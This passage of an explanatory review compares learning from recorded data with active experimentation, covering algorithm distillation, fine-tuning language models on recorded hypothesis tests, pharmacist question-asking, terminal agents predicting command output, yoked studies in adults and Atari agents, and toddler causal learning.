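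Someone still has to supply the labels, but in Dark Room, labels from agents trained by reinforcement learning worked about as well as perfect ones. The interactions also don't need numerical rewards. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), they contain only comparisons showing which of two options was preferable, and the transformer still generalised well to new tasks.

### Three kinds of record on one slot machine

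The same slot machine makes it possible to compare three kinds of record. Assume that each imitator fits its recordings perfectly, and that the recordings come from the following sources:

- *Success only.* An expert knows the best arm and always pulls it.
- *Improvement.* A learner tries every arm once in random order, then settles on one of the arms that paid out. If none did, it picks any arm.
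- *Labelled interactions.* A policy pulls arms at random, and a label names the best arm.

| Record | Chance of pulling arm 3 again after it fails on the first pull | Chance of ending up with the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 100% | 20% |
| Improvement | 0% | 47% |
| Labelled interactions | 8% | Approaches 100% as pulls accumulate |

The expert never changes arms, even when a pull gives no reward. An agent that imitates the expert therefore picks an arm at random and stays with it.

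The imitator of the learner does try every arm, but it also copies the learner's habit of choosing after a single trial of each. One trial is too few to identify the best arm reliably, because that arm pays out only 75% of the time and other arms often pay out too. Recordings of a learner that tested each arm more times before choosing would have been better to imitate.

The labelled interactions produce the best imitator here, even though they contain the worst play. The random policy never improves, but its pulls show what each arm does, and the labels show what to conclude from the results. The recordings must include histories about as long as those the imitator will be given.

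However, the transformer can't learn from labels to take an action that is useful only for the information it provides. If the machine has a button that reveals the best arm, pressing it will never be the label, because the expert doesn't need the button. The transformer may learn from the random policy's presses what the button reveals, but it will never press it. It could learn to do so from a recording of a learner who discovered the button.

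The same problem would arise in the blicket quiz. Someone who knows which objects are blickets should start the quiz at once, so a transformer trained with that action as the label would do the same and have to guess. To teach experimentation, the label should be the best action for someone who knows only what the record shows. Li and Simchi-Levi's recorded trials come close to this, because their expert chose each treatment based on the results so far. Lampinen and colleagues' expert also tests every variable before it acts, although the tests earn no reward.

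### Recordings of mediocre play

The imitator that settles too soon illustrates a general weakness of algorithm distillation. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) notes that models trained this way tend to reproduce the source algorithm's inefficient behaviour. It proposes also training the transformer to predict how the environment will respond, and using these predictions to plan. Recordings of an inefficient learner can still show correctly what each action leads to, so the model can learn accurate predictions from them.

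Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, dealt with recordings that contain neither steady improvement nor labels, such as a company's logs of ordinary users. They had the transformer imitate the recorded actions, but gave more weight to those that worked well:

weight = exp(A / η).

A is the action's advantage, which is how much more reward it led to than the recorded policy would usually earn from that state. If η is 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as an average one, and one with an advantage of −1 counts 0.37 times as much. A smaller η moves the imitator further from the recorded behaviour. The advantages aren't known, so a second transformer estimates them from the recordings.

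On slot machines, this method matched Thompson sampling. In many of the other tests, it came close to the decision-pretrained transformer without needing labels. But its weights depend on the recorded rewards, which can mislead in the same way as the doctor's records if the users acted on something the logs leave out.

### Larger models and unfamiliar tasks

Slot machines and small grids leave open whether these methods work across very different tasks. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, applied algorithm distillation to 87 tasks, mostly in simulated robotics. Recording a real learner on each task would have been expensive, so they made artificial histories by mixing a skilled demonstrator's actions with noise:

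action = (1 − ε) × demonstrator's action + ε × random action.

ε fell from 1 to 0 over each history, so play went from random to skilled. These recordings show improvement but no learning, because the improvement follows a schedule and doesn't depend on earlier results.

The trained model nevertheless got better with experience on its training tasks and nearly reached the demonstrators' level. It also adapted to changes in gravity and viscosity that weren't in the recordings, although more slowly. But it couldn't yet handle substantially new tasks.

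The successor, *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), switched to labelled interactions and expanded the training set to 209 tasks in ten domains, including driving and the control of heating in buildings. It held back 46 tasks for testing. The table shows how the model performed on these unseen tasks in four of the domains when given 2,500 recorded steps from a demonstrator. A score of 0% means random play and 100% means the demonstrator's level.

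| Domain of the unseen tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Driving (MetaDrive) | 102% |
| General control problems (ControlGym) | 100% |
| Energy use in buildings (SinerGym) | 92% |
| Energy use across a district (CityLearn) | 78% |

Without any demonstration, the model did about equally well in eight of the ten domains and worse in the other two, which involve manipulating objects with robot arms and hands. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are good at exploiting what they know but still limited in exploring.

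Even the eight good results may depend little on exploration. On the training tasks in four domains, the model performed close to the demonstrators' level from its first episode, so it needed hardly any trial and error. Some of the unseen tasks are also variations on familiar ones.

The recordings may have contributed to the weakness in exploration. Polubarov and colleagues again collected the interactions by adding noise to a skilled demonstrator's actions. Unless ε is 1, each action is biased towards the right answer, which breaks Lee and colleagues' condition that nobody acted on hidden knowledge. A model trained on these interactions could treat its own early guesses as clues to the right answer. Training on interactions from a policy without hidden knowledge of the task would show how much this bias affects exploration.

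## Fine-tuning language models on recorded tests and questions

The transformers that learned from slot machines and dark rooms started untrained, but a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about testing ideas. Recorded experiments may therefore only need to get it to do what that text describes. Researchers have tried this by fine-tuning language models, which means training them further on a smaller, specialised set of examples.

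### Guessing a rule about three numbers

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" might propose 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times without finding out that the guess is wrong. The six people whose first announced rule was correct had proposed, on average, 1.79 triples that did not fit their current guess for each one that did, compared with 0.24 for the others.

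*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a 45-round game for language models. In each round, the model guesses the hidden rule and proposes a triple, then learns whether the triple fits the rule. It never learns whether its guess was right. The game counts as a success if any guess was correct, so the model doesn't have to recognise the right answer or decide when to stop.

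Suppose a game starts with 12, −36, −36, the hidden rule is "all three are even", and the model guesses "the last two are equal". The triples 2, 4, 4 and 4, 6, 6 fit both rules, so testing them does not refute the guess. Testing 2, 4, 6 does, because that triple fits the hidden rule but not the guess.

Without special instructions, all the models proposed more agreeing triples than contrary ones. Models that proposed more contrary triples than other models did tended to succeed more often. Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. In "Think in opposites", they told the model to pick a feature of an earlier triple and test a triple with the opposite feature. In "Dual goal", they told it to look for two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't.

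In the six cases where the model reasoned at length before answering, these instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. In the five cases without such reasoning, the average was 19% without the instructions, 25% with thinking in opposites, and 13% with the dual goal.

A contrary test isn't always the better one. If the guess is "all even" and the hidden rule is "all divisible by 4", the triple 2, 6, 10 fits the guess but breaks the rule, so testing it refutes the guess. Klayman and Ha made this point in 1987. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge it and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. Some are narrow, though, such as "all cube numbers", so the share of contrary tests is only a rough measure of how well a model experiments.

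### Training on the tests that the instruction produced

Jhaveri and colleagues next tried to make the improvement last without the instruction. They used models from the Qwen3 family with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and proceeded as follows:

1. A teacher model played 1,600 games with the instruction to think in opposites. At 45 tests per game, this produced 72,000 recorded tests, including those from games it never solved.
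2. The researchers replaced the instruction in each record with the ordinary description of the game.
3. A student model trained to predict the teacher's reasoning and its next test from the record up to that point.

The loss for each recorded test is

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | ordinary prompt, history, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's response. This is behavioural cloning. Kutasov and colleagues had likewise removed the instructions behind their transcripts before training on them. The teacher knew a strategy that the record leaves out, but it didn't know the hidden rule, so its tests contain no secret clues to the rule that could lead to self-delusion.

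The table shows how the students did on new rules without any special instruction.

| Student | Teacher | Success before training | Success after | Contrary tests per agreeing test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8B, thinking in opposites | 21% | 35% | 0.15, 0.31 |
| 32B | 32B, thinking in opposites | 41% | 64% | 0.14, 0.33 |
| 8B | 32B, ordinary prompt | 21% | 44% | 0.15, 0.22 |
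| 8B | 32B, thinking in opposites | 21% | 59% | 0.15, 0.38 |

The 8B model's gain from its own recordings was not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.053), but the other three gains in success were clearly significant. For the last student, the paper's significance test implies a success rate of 65% instead of 59%.

Students seem to have learned more than a preference for contrary tests. In the third row, the 8B model doubled its success rate by imitating a larger model that had no special instruction, even though its share of contrary tests did not rise significantly.

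The student may also have learned which rules to consider. The evaluation used 80 games but only 16 rules, many of which closely resemble rules from training. Training included "all even", "ascending" and "all end with 6", and the evaluation included "all odd", "descending" and "all end with 1". Jhaveri and colleagues trained only on the turns in which the teacher chose a test, to avoid teaching the answers, but those turns include the teacher's reasoning, which can mention candidate rules.

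### What the models could already do

Before these experiments, most of the models had been through reinforcement learning or had learned from the outputs of models that had. The comparisons therefore isolate the effect of the added recordings. Unlike the experiments with small networks, they don't show what a model could learn about experimentation from recordings alone.

With the instruction but no extra training, the 8B model succeeded in 36% of games and the 32B model in 61%. After training on their own recordings, they succeeded in 35% and 64% without the instruction. The training mostly taught the models to do by default what they could already do when instructed.

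The 8B student that learned from the larger model's contrary tests scored 59%, well above the 36% it reached with the instruction. Passive training therefore gave the student a skill that it hadn't been able to use on request before. The result doesn't show where the skill originally came from, because the larger model had its own history of training.

### From number rules to blickets and mathematics

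Knowing number rules helps little in finding out which objects switch on a machine, so the blicket task better tests whether the students learned a general way of experimenting. Jhaveri and colleagues used four or eight objects, of which two or three were blickets. Besides the usual conjunctive and disjunctive rules, they included machines that light up only when exactly one blicket is on them. A model had to name every blicket and the correct rule.

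The 32B student improved from 57% to 77% over 192 games, and its ratio of contrary tests to agreeing tests rose from 0.54 to 0.88. It had trained only on number rules, so this is good evidence that the strategy transferred. But the untrained 32B model scored 86% when prompted to think in opposites, so the student had not fully learned the strategy.

None of the 8B students improved significantly. They scored between 34% and 38%, compared with 32% before training. Even the student that had nearly tripled its success on number rules did not improve significantly, which suggests that much of what it had learned was specific to those rules.

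The results were reversed for mathematics. The models attempted competition problems and could retry up to five times after being told their answer was wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues expected that a model that had learned to question its guesses would be more likely to abandon a faulty line of reasoning.

| Model | AIME 2025, before and after training | Beyond AIME, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
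| 8B | 33%, 60% | 30%, 40% |
| 32B | 73%, 80% | 52%, 54% |

Only the 8B model's gains were statistically significant. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the 8B model's gain there amounts to eight more solved problems. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the 32B model had less room to improve.

The link to experimentation is loose, because the model doesn't choose a test and learns only that its answer was wrong. The comparison also lacks a student trained on ordinary games without the instruction, so we can't tell whether the contrary tests caused the improvement or whether any practice at revising guesses would have worked as well.

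### Imitating an algorithm that explores

A programmer can also write the demonstrator, as in the graph experiments. In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) described slot-machine problems to language models in words. In one version, the model works for a clothing shop and repeatedly chooses which of five or 20 items to recommend. In another, it recommends films to users with different tastes. In both, it sees its earlier choices and their rewards, and has to learn from them what to recommend.

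The demonstrator was the upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, which always chooses the option with the highest score. In the clothing shop, the score is

score = average reward so far + α √(log t / N),

where t is the number of rounds so far, N is how often the algorithm has chosen this option, and α sets how much it explores. Suppose that α is 1 and 20 rounds have passed. A jacket that earned a reward in four of ten rounds scores 0.4 + 0.55 = 0.95. A coat that failed in its only round scores 0 + 1.73 = 1.73, so UCB tries the coat again.

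Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model by 2024 standards, on UCB's choices. Like the choices of Li and Simchi-Levi's expert, these depend only on the visible record. The fine-tuned model performed nearly as well as UCB on film recommendations, and across the tasks, smaller models with this kind of help could outperform larger ones without it. These results showed early on that a language model can learn an exploration rule from recordings and use it on problems with different descriptions, though they are weak evidence of how well current models explore.

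### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

*EVOLvE* leaves open whether a model would explore better if it practised on the slot machines itself. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) compares the two methods by training some language models to imitate recorded games by an expert algorithm and others by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used several rewards, including one based on regret (the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm) and one for matching an expert algorithm's choice.

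Models trained with either method beat the original models and came close to UCB and Thompson sampling. They also handled games six times as long as those in training and other families of slot machine. A model could therefore learn to play unfamiliar machines competitively by imitation, without any practice.

But both methods made the models greedier. The fine-tuned models were more likely than the originals to stop exploring too early and get stuck on an inferior arm. Average regret can hide this. Suppose the best arm pays out 20 percentage points more often than the others, and a game lasts 100 rounds. A careful player who spends 20 rounds on inferior arms has an expected loss of 4 rewards in every game. A greedy player who finds the best arm at once in four games out of five, but never finds it in the fifth, loses nothing in the first four and an expected 20 rewards in the fifth, which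 also averages 4 per game.

The two players are equally good for a shop that only cares about total sales, but the greedy player is worse for a scientist because it reaches the wrong conclusion in one game out of five. The imitator that copied a learner's habit of settling after one trial of each arm had the same weakness. In *When Greedy Wins*, reinforcement learning also produced this weakness, so it isn't unique to passive training.

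### Learning what to ask from pharmacists' conversations

Asking a question is also a kind of test, and companies have many records of experts asking questions. *Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 1,600 conversations in which pharmacists questioned patients about their symptoms, and kept another 400 for evaluation.

Their method, Learn-to-Ask, uses the rest of each conversation to judge what the model should do at a given point. A language model reads what came next and lists the important facts that the pharmacist went on to collect. The model in training then proposes its own question and says whether the conversation should continue. Leaving aside an adjustment for format and length, its reward is

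reward = S × (1 + β × Q).

S is 1 if the model's decision to continue or stop matches the pharmacist's, and 0 otherwise. Q is 1 for a question that precisely targets one of the listed facts, 0.5 for a relevant but imprecise question, and 0 for an irrelevant one. If β is 1, a precise question scores 2, an irrelevant one scores 1, and stopping too early scores 0.

The training uses reinforcement learning, but a grader scores the model's questions against the recorded conversation, and no patient answers them. The model therefore still gets all its information about patients passively.

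| Model | Training | Precise questions | Stopped when nothing was left to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 13% | 16% |
| 7B | Behavioural cloning | 8% | 74% |
| 7B | Learn-to-Ask | 41% | 93% |
| 32B | None | 13% | 52% |
| 32B | Behavioural cloning | 11% | 87% |
| 32B | Learn-to-Ask | 37% | 88% |

Cloning taught the models when to stop but made their questions worse. Wei and colleagues explain that cloning rewards a model only for asking the question the pharmacist asked next. One pharmacist might ask about fever and then cough, and another might do the reverse. Both orders are fine, but a model trained on either recording is rewarded for only one. This can't be the whole explanation, because a clone that had learned both orders would ask about fever first half the time and cough first the other half, and either question would be useful. With only 1,600 conversations to learn from, the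 clones may have memorised too much.

The comparison also favours Learn-to-Ask because the evaluation uses the same kind of score as the training. A question that no pharmacist asked gets no credit, even if it would have revealed something important. Wei and colleagues note that the pharmacists tended to finish within three to five turns, and that the model learns to keep conversations short too. If the pharmacists rarely asked about allergies, the model will also rarely ask about them.

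Wei and colleagues suggest that their method approximates causal reasoning. They treat each question as an intervention and the information that followed as its intended outcome, assuming that the expert's questions were nearly optimal. The model learns to pursue the outcome instead of copying the question. They call this a heuristic and acknowledge that it can't estimate what would have happened after a question that nobody asked.

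None of their offline experiments test this interpretation. A test would have to compare the model's predictions about an unrecorded question with patients' actual answers to it. The rest of a recorded conversation can also include facts that were worth collecting only because of an answer the patient has not yet given. For example, if a pharmacist asks for a temperature after the patient reports a fever, a question about temperature earns full credit even before anyone has mentioned fever. Over many conversations, asking about fever should earn credit more often than asking for a temperature, but this requires enough similar conversations in which the patient had no fever.

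Alibaba, the company behind the research, also used a model trained this way in an online service that recommends medicines. According to Wei and colleagues, conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as in historical data from a service run by people. The comparison wasn't randomised, so differences between the customers could account for some of the gain. A higher purchase rate also doesn't show that the model asked better diagnostic questions.

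### Predicting results as well as actions

In all of these methods, the recorded results help the model choose an action, but it doesn't have to predict them. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, changed this for models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Their loss is

loss = −(Σ log p(action tokens) + λ Σ log p(result tokens)) / (number of action tokens + λ × number of result tokens).

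The action tokens are the demonstrator's reasoning and commands, and the result tokens are what the terminal printed in response. The usual method sets λ to 0, which leaves the result tokens out of the loss. Setting λ to 1 gives both kinds of token equal weight. Suppose a record has one action token and one result token, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The usual loss is 0.11, but the average loss over both tokens is 0.40, so the model still has something to learn about what the command does. If the log contains everything the demonstrator saw, these results are interventional data.

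Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 recorded sessions by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. About 45% of the tokens in these recordings were results. The researchers then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded success on 2,392 other terminal tasks and did not require either version to predict results.

The main test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks. A second benchmark, aider-polyglot, contains 225 code-editing tasks of a kind absent from training. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt and, for Terminal-Bench, in at least one of 16 attempts.

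| Model | Stage | Predicted during imitation | Terminal-Bench, 1 attempt | Terminal-Bench, 16 attempts | aider-polyglot, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | After imitation | Actions | 4.5 | 16.9 | 1.4 |
| 4B | After imitation | Actions and results | 4.4 | 18.0 | 1.0 |
| 4B | After reinforcement learning | Actions | 5.6 | 18.0 | 9.7 |
| 4B | After reinforcement learning | Actions and results | 7.2 | 19.1 | 13.9 |
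| 8B | After imitation | Actions | 9.2 | 24.7 | 3.9 |
| 8B | After imitation | Actions and results | 7.9 | 22.5 | 4.4 |
| 8B | After reinforcement learning | Actions | 12.3 | 23.6 | 12.7 |
| 8B | After reinforcement learning | Actions and results | 11.0 | 27.0 | 14.2 |

After imitation, predicting results made little difference, and the 8B model did slightly worse on Terminal-Bench. The benefit appeared once the models started to act. For the 4B model, it was clearest on code editing, where the score rose to 13.9% instead of 9.7%. The 8B model became less reliable in a single attempt but solved more tasks over 16 attempts, 24 instead of 21. The standard errors on Terminal-Bench are about 0.5 percentage points for one attempt and 1.3 for 16, and they don't include variation between training runs. The smaller differences may therefore be due to chance.

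Reinforcement learning narrowed the behaviour of the 8B model that had predicted only actions. It solved more tasks at the first attempt but slightly fewer over 16 attempts. This resembles the greediness in *When Greedy Wins*, where models also improved on average while exploring less. Predicting results during imitation seems to have prevented this in the other 8B model, since its score over 16 attempts rose from 22.5% to 27.0%.

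Zhang and colleagues looked for the reason in the training. At first, learning to predict the demonstrator's commands also helped the model predict the terminal's output, but this benefit disappeared within 20 training steps. A model that continued to train only on commands became worse at predicting the output than it had been before fine-tuning.

The results must also be paired with the actions that produced them. Replacing them with results from other sessions lowered the 8B model's score after imitation from 7.9% to 3.7%. A model trained only on results solved no tasks.

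The models trained to predict results kept more variety in their commands, mainly in the options and file names that follow the first few tokens. Making the choices of the model without this training more random did not produce the same benefit, so the variety had to be in useful places. In one task, which only a model trained to predict results solved, the model changed an emulator's launch settings one at a time until it found a memory setting that worked. An experimenter would work the same way, but this is a single example, and the benchmarks measure only whether a model completes the task, not whether it chooses informative tests.

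## Same evidence, different learning: yoked comparisons in people and agents

*When Greedy Wins* found that imitation and practice both taught language models to play slot machines well. But a model that practises sees different games from one that imitates, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of acting from the effect of the data. A yoked comparison separates them by giving a passive learner exactly the data that an active learner generated. If the active learner still learns more, a difference in data can't be the reason.

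*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes a classic psychology experiment in which Held and Hein (1963) linked two young animals so that both received the same visual input, but only one controlled the pair's movements. Only that animal developed adequate vision.

### Adults who tested a machine and adults who watched

Samiei and colleagues made this kind of comparison with the blicket task. They used four objects and called the blickets "nexioms", so that participants would bring less prior knowledge to the task. The 306 adults formed three groups of 102:

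- *Explorers* tested any combination of objects they liked and decided when to stop.
- *Observers* each watched the tests and results of one explorer.
- *Proposers* each suggested their own tests, but received the outcomes of an explorer's tests instead.

Half of each group had a conjunctive machine, which needs all the nexioms at once, and half had a disjunctive machine, which needs only one. Participants then said which objects were nexioms and which of the two rules their machine followed. The table shows the share of correct answers for the conjunctive machine. An answer about the objects counted as correct only if the whole set was right.

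| | Explorers | Observers | Proposers | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set of objects | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Rule | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

With 51 people per group, chance is unlikely to explain the 24-percentage-point gap between explorers and observers on the objects, but it could explain the 13-point gap on the rule. The groups generally did better with the disjunctive machine, and the explorers still did best.

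A perfect reasoner would have drawn the same conclusions from watching the tests as from running them, so the gap must come from how people used the evidence. One possible reason is that explorers could continue until they had answered their own questions, while observers had to stop when someone else was satisfied. Explorers ran an average of 9.6 tests on the conjunctive machine. The 34 who got both the objects and the rule right averaged 11.2, so the other 17 averaged only about six. The observers paired with those 17 had to work with the same short records.

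Samiei and colleagues say in their introduction that the proposers did as poorly as the observers, but their results show that the proposers did much worse at identifying the objects, and hardly better than guessing. They conclude that people benefit from exploring when they see the results of the tests they chose, and that planning a test is not enough.

But the proposers may have had worse evidence. Samiei and colleagues don't specify whether proposers could see which objects the explorer had tested. Suppose A and B are the nexioms on a conjunctive machine. A proposer suggests testing A alone, but the explorer tests A and B together, and the machine lights up. A proposer who sees only the result will reasonably conclude that A is enough. If proposers saw only the results, they and the explorers had different data, and the comparison was not truly yoked. If they did see the explorer's tests,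 planning their own may have distracted them from watching.

Earlier studies found that adults are bad at recognising conjunctive rules, which Samiei and colleagues attribute to passive learning. Passive learning can only be part of the explanation, because their own observers chose the right rule 69% of the time. The earlier studies also gave adults limited and ambiguous evidence, whereas these observers usually saw a longer series of tests that someone had chosen to identify the rule.

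### Why another person's tests may be less useful

In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) propose that choosing a test helps because people choose tests that bear on the idea they currently have in mind, while an observer may have a different idea. They call this a hypothesis-dependent sampling bias. Another possible explanation is that choosing a test simply makes people pay more attention.

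In their task, people learn which of two channels a television antenna receives. The antennas vary in size and angle. Suppose only size matters and the channel changes at a size of 300. An explorer who has narrowed the boundary to between 280 and 320 will try an antenna of size 300, whatever its angle, and halve the remaining range. An observer who suspects that angle matters will see a series of antennas of similar size at arbitrary angles. These results may eventually refute the observer's idea, but by then the observer may have forgotten the earlier antennas that helped locate the boundary. A learner who remembered everything and considered all possible rules at once would not have this problem.

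An earlier experiment fits this account. In *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, Markant and Gureckis (2010) divided 180 students into three groups. Explorers designed their own antennas, a second group saw an explorer's antennas, and a third saw random ones. The explorers were the most accurate. Those who tested closer to the true boundary tended to score higher, but students who watched these well-placed tests did no better than other observers. A lack of motivation alone may not explain this, since better evidence might still be expected to help unmotivated observers.

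But explorers also had more time. They could adjust each antenna for as long as they liked, while observers saw it for a quarter of a second before the channel appeared and for another 1.5 seconds afterward. MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, had observers wait two seconds for the channel to appear and then click on it to continue. Observers still did worse than the explorers whose data they saw, so brief viewing probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

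Choosing tests helps less when people don't think of the right kind of rule. In the 2014 study, choosing tests improved accuracy when the channel depended on one feature but not when it depended on a combination of both. However, the 2010 study and MacDonald and Frank found an advantage in both cases. *The impact of biased hypothesis generation on self-directed learning* (Markant, 2016) let everyone choose their own tests and varied the shapes. The table shows average accuracy.

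| Shapes | Rule based on one feature | Rule combining two features |
|---|---|---|
| Circles with a line at an angle | 94% | 71% |
| Rectangles | 81% | 88% |

People easily compare a rectangle's height with its width, so they readily think of rules that combine the two. They don't as naturally compare a circle's size with the angle of a line. All four groups were equally free to experiment, but people learned best when the shapes made the right kind of rule easy to think of.

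### Language models as explorers

Samiei and colleagues also let six language models choose their own tests. Each model played 24 games with each rule. GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in 22 games with the conjunctive machine and in all 24 with the disjunctive one. The table compares the models' shares of fully correct answers with those of the adult explorers.

| | Conjunctive | Disjunctive |
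|---|---|---|
| Adult explorers | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

GPT-5 therefore did better than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that models lagged behind the top human explorers on conjunctive machines, but they defined this group by its perfect accuracy, so no model could have beaten it. The games with each rule used only six different pairs of blickets, each repeated four times with the models' random variation turned off, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 24 independent games.

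These results don't show whether passive training works. Every model chose its own tests, and none received the record of another model's tests. Samiei and colleagues state that models do not consistently gain from choosing their own interventions, but they did not make the comparison needed to support this. GPT-5 may also have learned to experiment partly by acting during its earlier training.

### Two game-playing agents with the same experience

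To find out what passive training does, researchers have to control the training. Ostrovski and colleagues did this by training pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. They call the method tandem learning, after the bicycle on which both riders travel the same route but only the front one steers.

Each agent is a neural network that estimates the value of every available action, meaning the total reward it can expect afterward, with later rewards counting for less. When it plays, it usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Both agents train on the same batches of data in the same order, and all of that data comes from the active agent's play. Their networks differ only in their random starting settings. The passive agent plays only so that the researchers can measure its progress.

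The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were sufficient for the active agent. Ostrovski and colleagues report that after 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in over 75% of the situations in their shared data, averaged across the games.

In a hypothetical example, the best action is worth 10 and another is worth 6. The active agent correctly ranks the second action lower and seldom takes it. The passive agent's network estimates that action's value at 11, and the shared data contain too few examples to correct the error, so the passive agent chooses the worse action when it plays. An active agent with the same wrong estimate would have tried the action, received less than expected and lowered its estimate. The shared data therefore correct the active agent's mistakes but not necessarily the passive agent's, just as an observer may not get answers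 to their own questions from an explorer's tests.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested three factors that might contribute to the gap.

**Bootstrapping.** The agents learn partly from their own estimates:

new estimate for an action = reward + γ × estimated value of the next action,

where γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. An estimate that is too high can therefore raise other estimates too. The researchers replaced the passive agent's targets with the active agent's, so that both networks learned from identical numbers. This stopped the passive agent from overestimating values relative to the active one, but narrowed the gap in performance only slightly. Bootstrapping therefore makes the problem worse but does not cause it.

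When the active agent took random actions more often, the passive agent's performance came closer to the active agent's. Having the game sometimes randomly repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one made no substantial difference. These results suggest that the passive agent needed to see the results of more alternative actions, not just more varied data.

**Generalisation by the network.** A network estimates the value of rare actions partly from what it has learned about common ones, and these estimates may be wrong. When the passive agent shared all but the last layer of the active agent's network and trained only that layer, it performed as well as the active agent. Its performance fell as it trained more layers itself.

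The evidence therefore points to the last two factors combined, with the network generalising wrongly about actions that are rare in the data. Too little training was not the cause, since extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse.

In another experiment, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained active agent. The active agent stopped learning but continued to play, and the copy trained on its games. In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance soon collapsed, even though the games it learned from were played with its own original strategy. Its performance also collapsed when it learned only to predict the total rewards that had actually followed each recorded action. Its predictions for the recorded actions improved, but its play got worse because it still misjudged actions that seldom appeared in the recordings.

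The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half did.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed source of data. But they cite earlier work in which passive agents learned well from records of all 200 million steps of another agent's training, and suggest that the amount of data explains the difference. Their own agents sampled from only the most recent million steps. Giving the passive agent a larger store of past experience helped somewhat, though it mostly delayed the decline.

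The result also doesn't apply directly to behavioural cloning, because a clone doesn't have to estimate the value of actions the demonstrator avoided. Ostrovski and colleagues did not test cloning, but in one variation the passive network learned to reproduce the active network's estimates for every action. This greatly reduced the gap, and closed it in some games. So copying a skilled agent's judgements was much easier than working out what to do from its experience.

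### Toddlers who learned causes by watching

Young children can learn what causes what from other people's interventions. Waismeyer, Meltzoff and Gopnik (2015), in *Causal learning from probabilistic events in 24-month-olds*, had 32 toddlers watch an adult place each of two objects on a box six times. One object made a machine 30 centimetres away release a marble four times out of six, and the other did so twice. The adult never explained what was happening, and the toddlers couldn't handle the objects until their own turn. When it came, 23 of the 32 chose the object that had worked more often.

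Copying what the adult did most often would not have helped, because the adult used both objects equally. In a second experiment with different toddlers, it would have led to the wrong choice. Both objects now released four marbles, but the adult needed six attempts with one and 12 with the other. A learner that chose each object as often as the adult did would pick the less reliable one two-thirds of the time. The toddlers again tended to choose the more reliable object, so they must have taken the results into account. They did have some experience with the box, though, from trying two other objects on it during a warm-up.

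Meltzoff, Waismeyer and Gopnik (2012), in *Learning About Causes From People*, investigated whether young children give special weight to the results of actions they see others perform. An adult did the same thing with two objects, but only one had an effect. According to Waismeyer and colleagues, the toddlers then used the effective object and looked towards the effect before it happened.

Toddlers seem to find it harder to learn how to act from events that nobody causes than from events that someone causes. *Mind the Gap* describes an experiment in which a block moved across a stage and touched a base, and a toy airplane then began to spin. Two-year-olds learned to expect the spinning as well as children who were almost four. But when an experimenter asked the children to make the toy go, the older ones readily tried to use the block and the toddlers did not. The contrast resembles the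 one between observational and interventional data, but the experiments also differed in their equipment and procedure.

These studies show that observers can learn a lot, even if they learn less than people who act. They don't show that watching is as good as acting, because they did not compare the toddlers with others who had generated the same evidence themselves. The adults who watched someone else test the conjunctive machine also learned from watching, and identified its objects far more often than chance.

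### Learning about one machine and learning to investigate

The yoked studies of adults tested what people had learned about the system they had just seen, not whether they had learned an experimentation strategy. A person can be wrong about which objects activate a machine and still notice a useful method, such as adding one object at a time until the machine lights up. Such mistakes therefore matter less for an imitator like Lampinen and colleagues', which runs its own tests on each new graph.

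MacDonald and Frank's second experiment comes closer to measuring how passive learning affects later testing. One group saw a block of random antennas and then designed their own, while another did the reverse. The passive-first group improved more, and the antennas it designed were closer to the true boundary. But it had seen 16 antennas and answered test questions before designing any, whereas the other group started with no experience. The study therefore shows that passive examples were better preparation than nothing, but not that they were better than practice. People may also have chosen better tests because they already had some idea of where the boundary was, which would not help them with a different kind of problem.

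MacDonald and Frank also cite research by Klahr and Nigam on teaching children to design controlled experiments, in which only one thing changes at a time. Primary-school children learned this principle less effectively by exploring on their own than by being taught it. In this case the children were learning how to experiment, and freedom to experiment was not enough to teach them to do it well.

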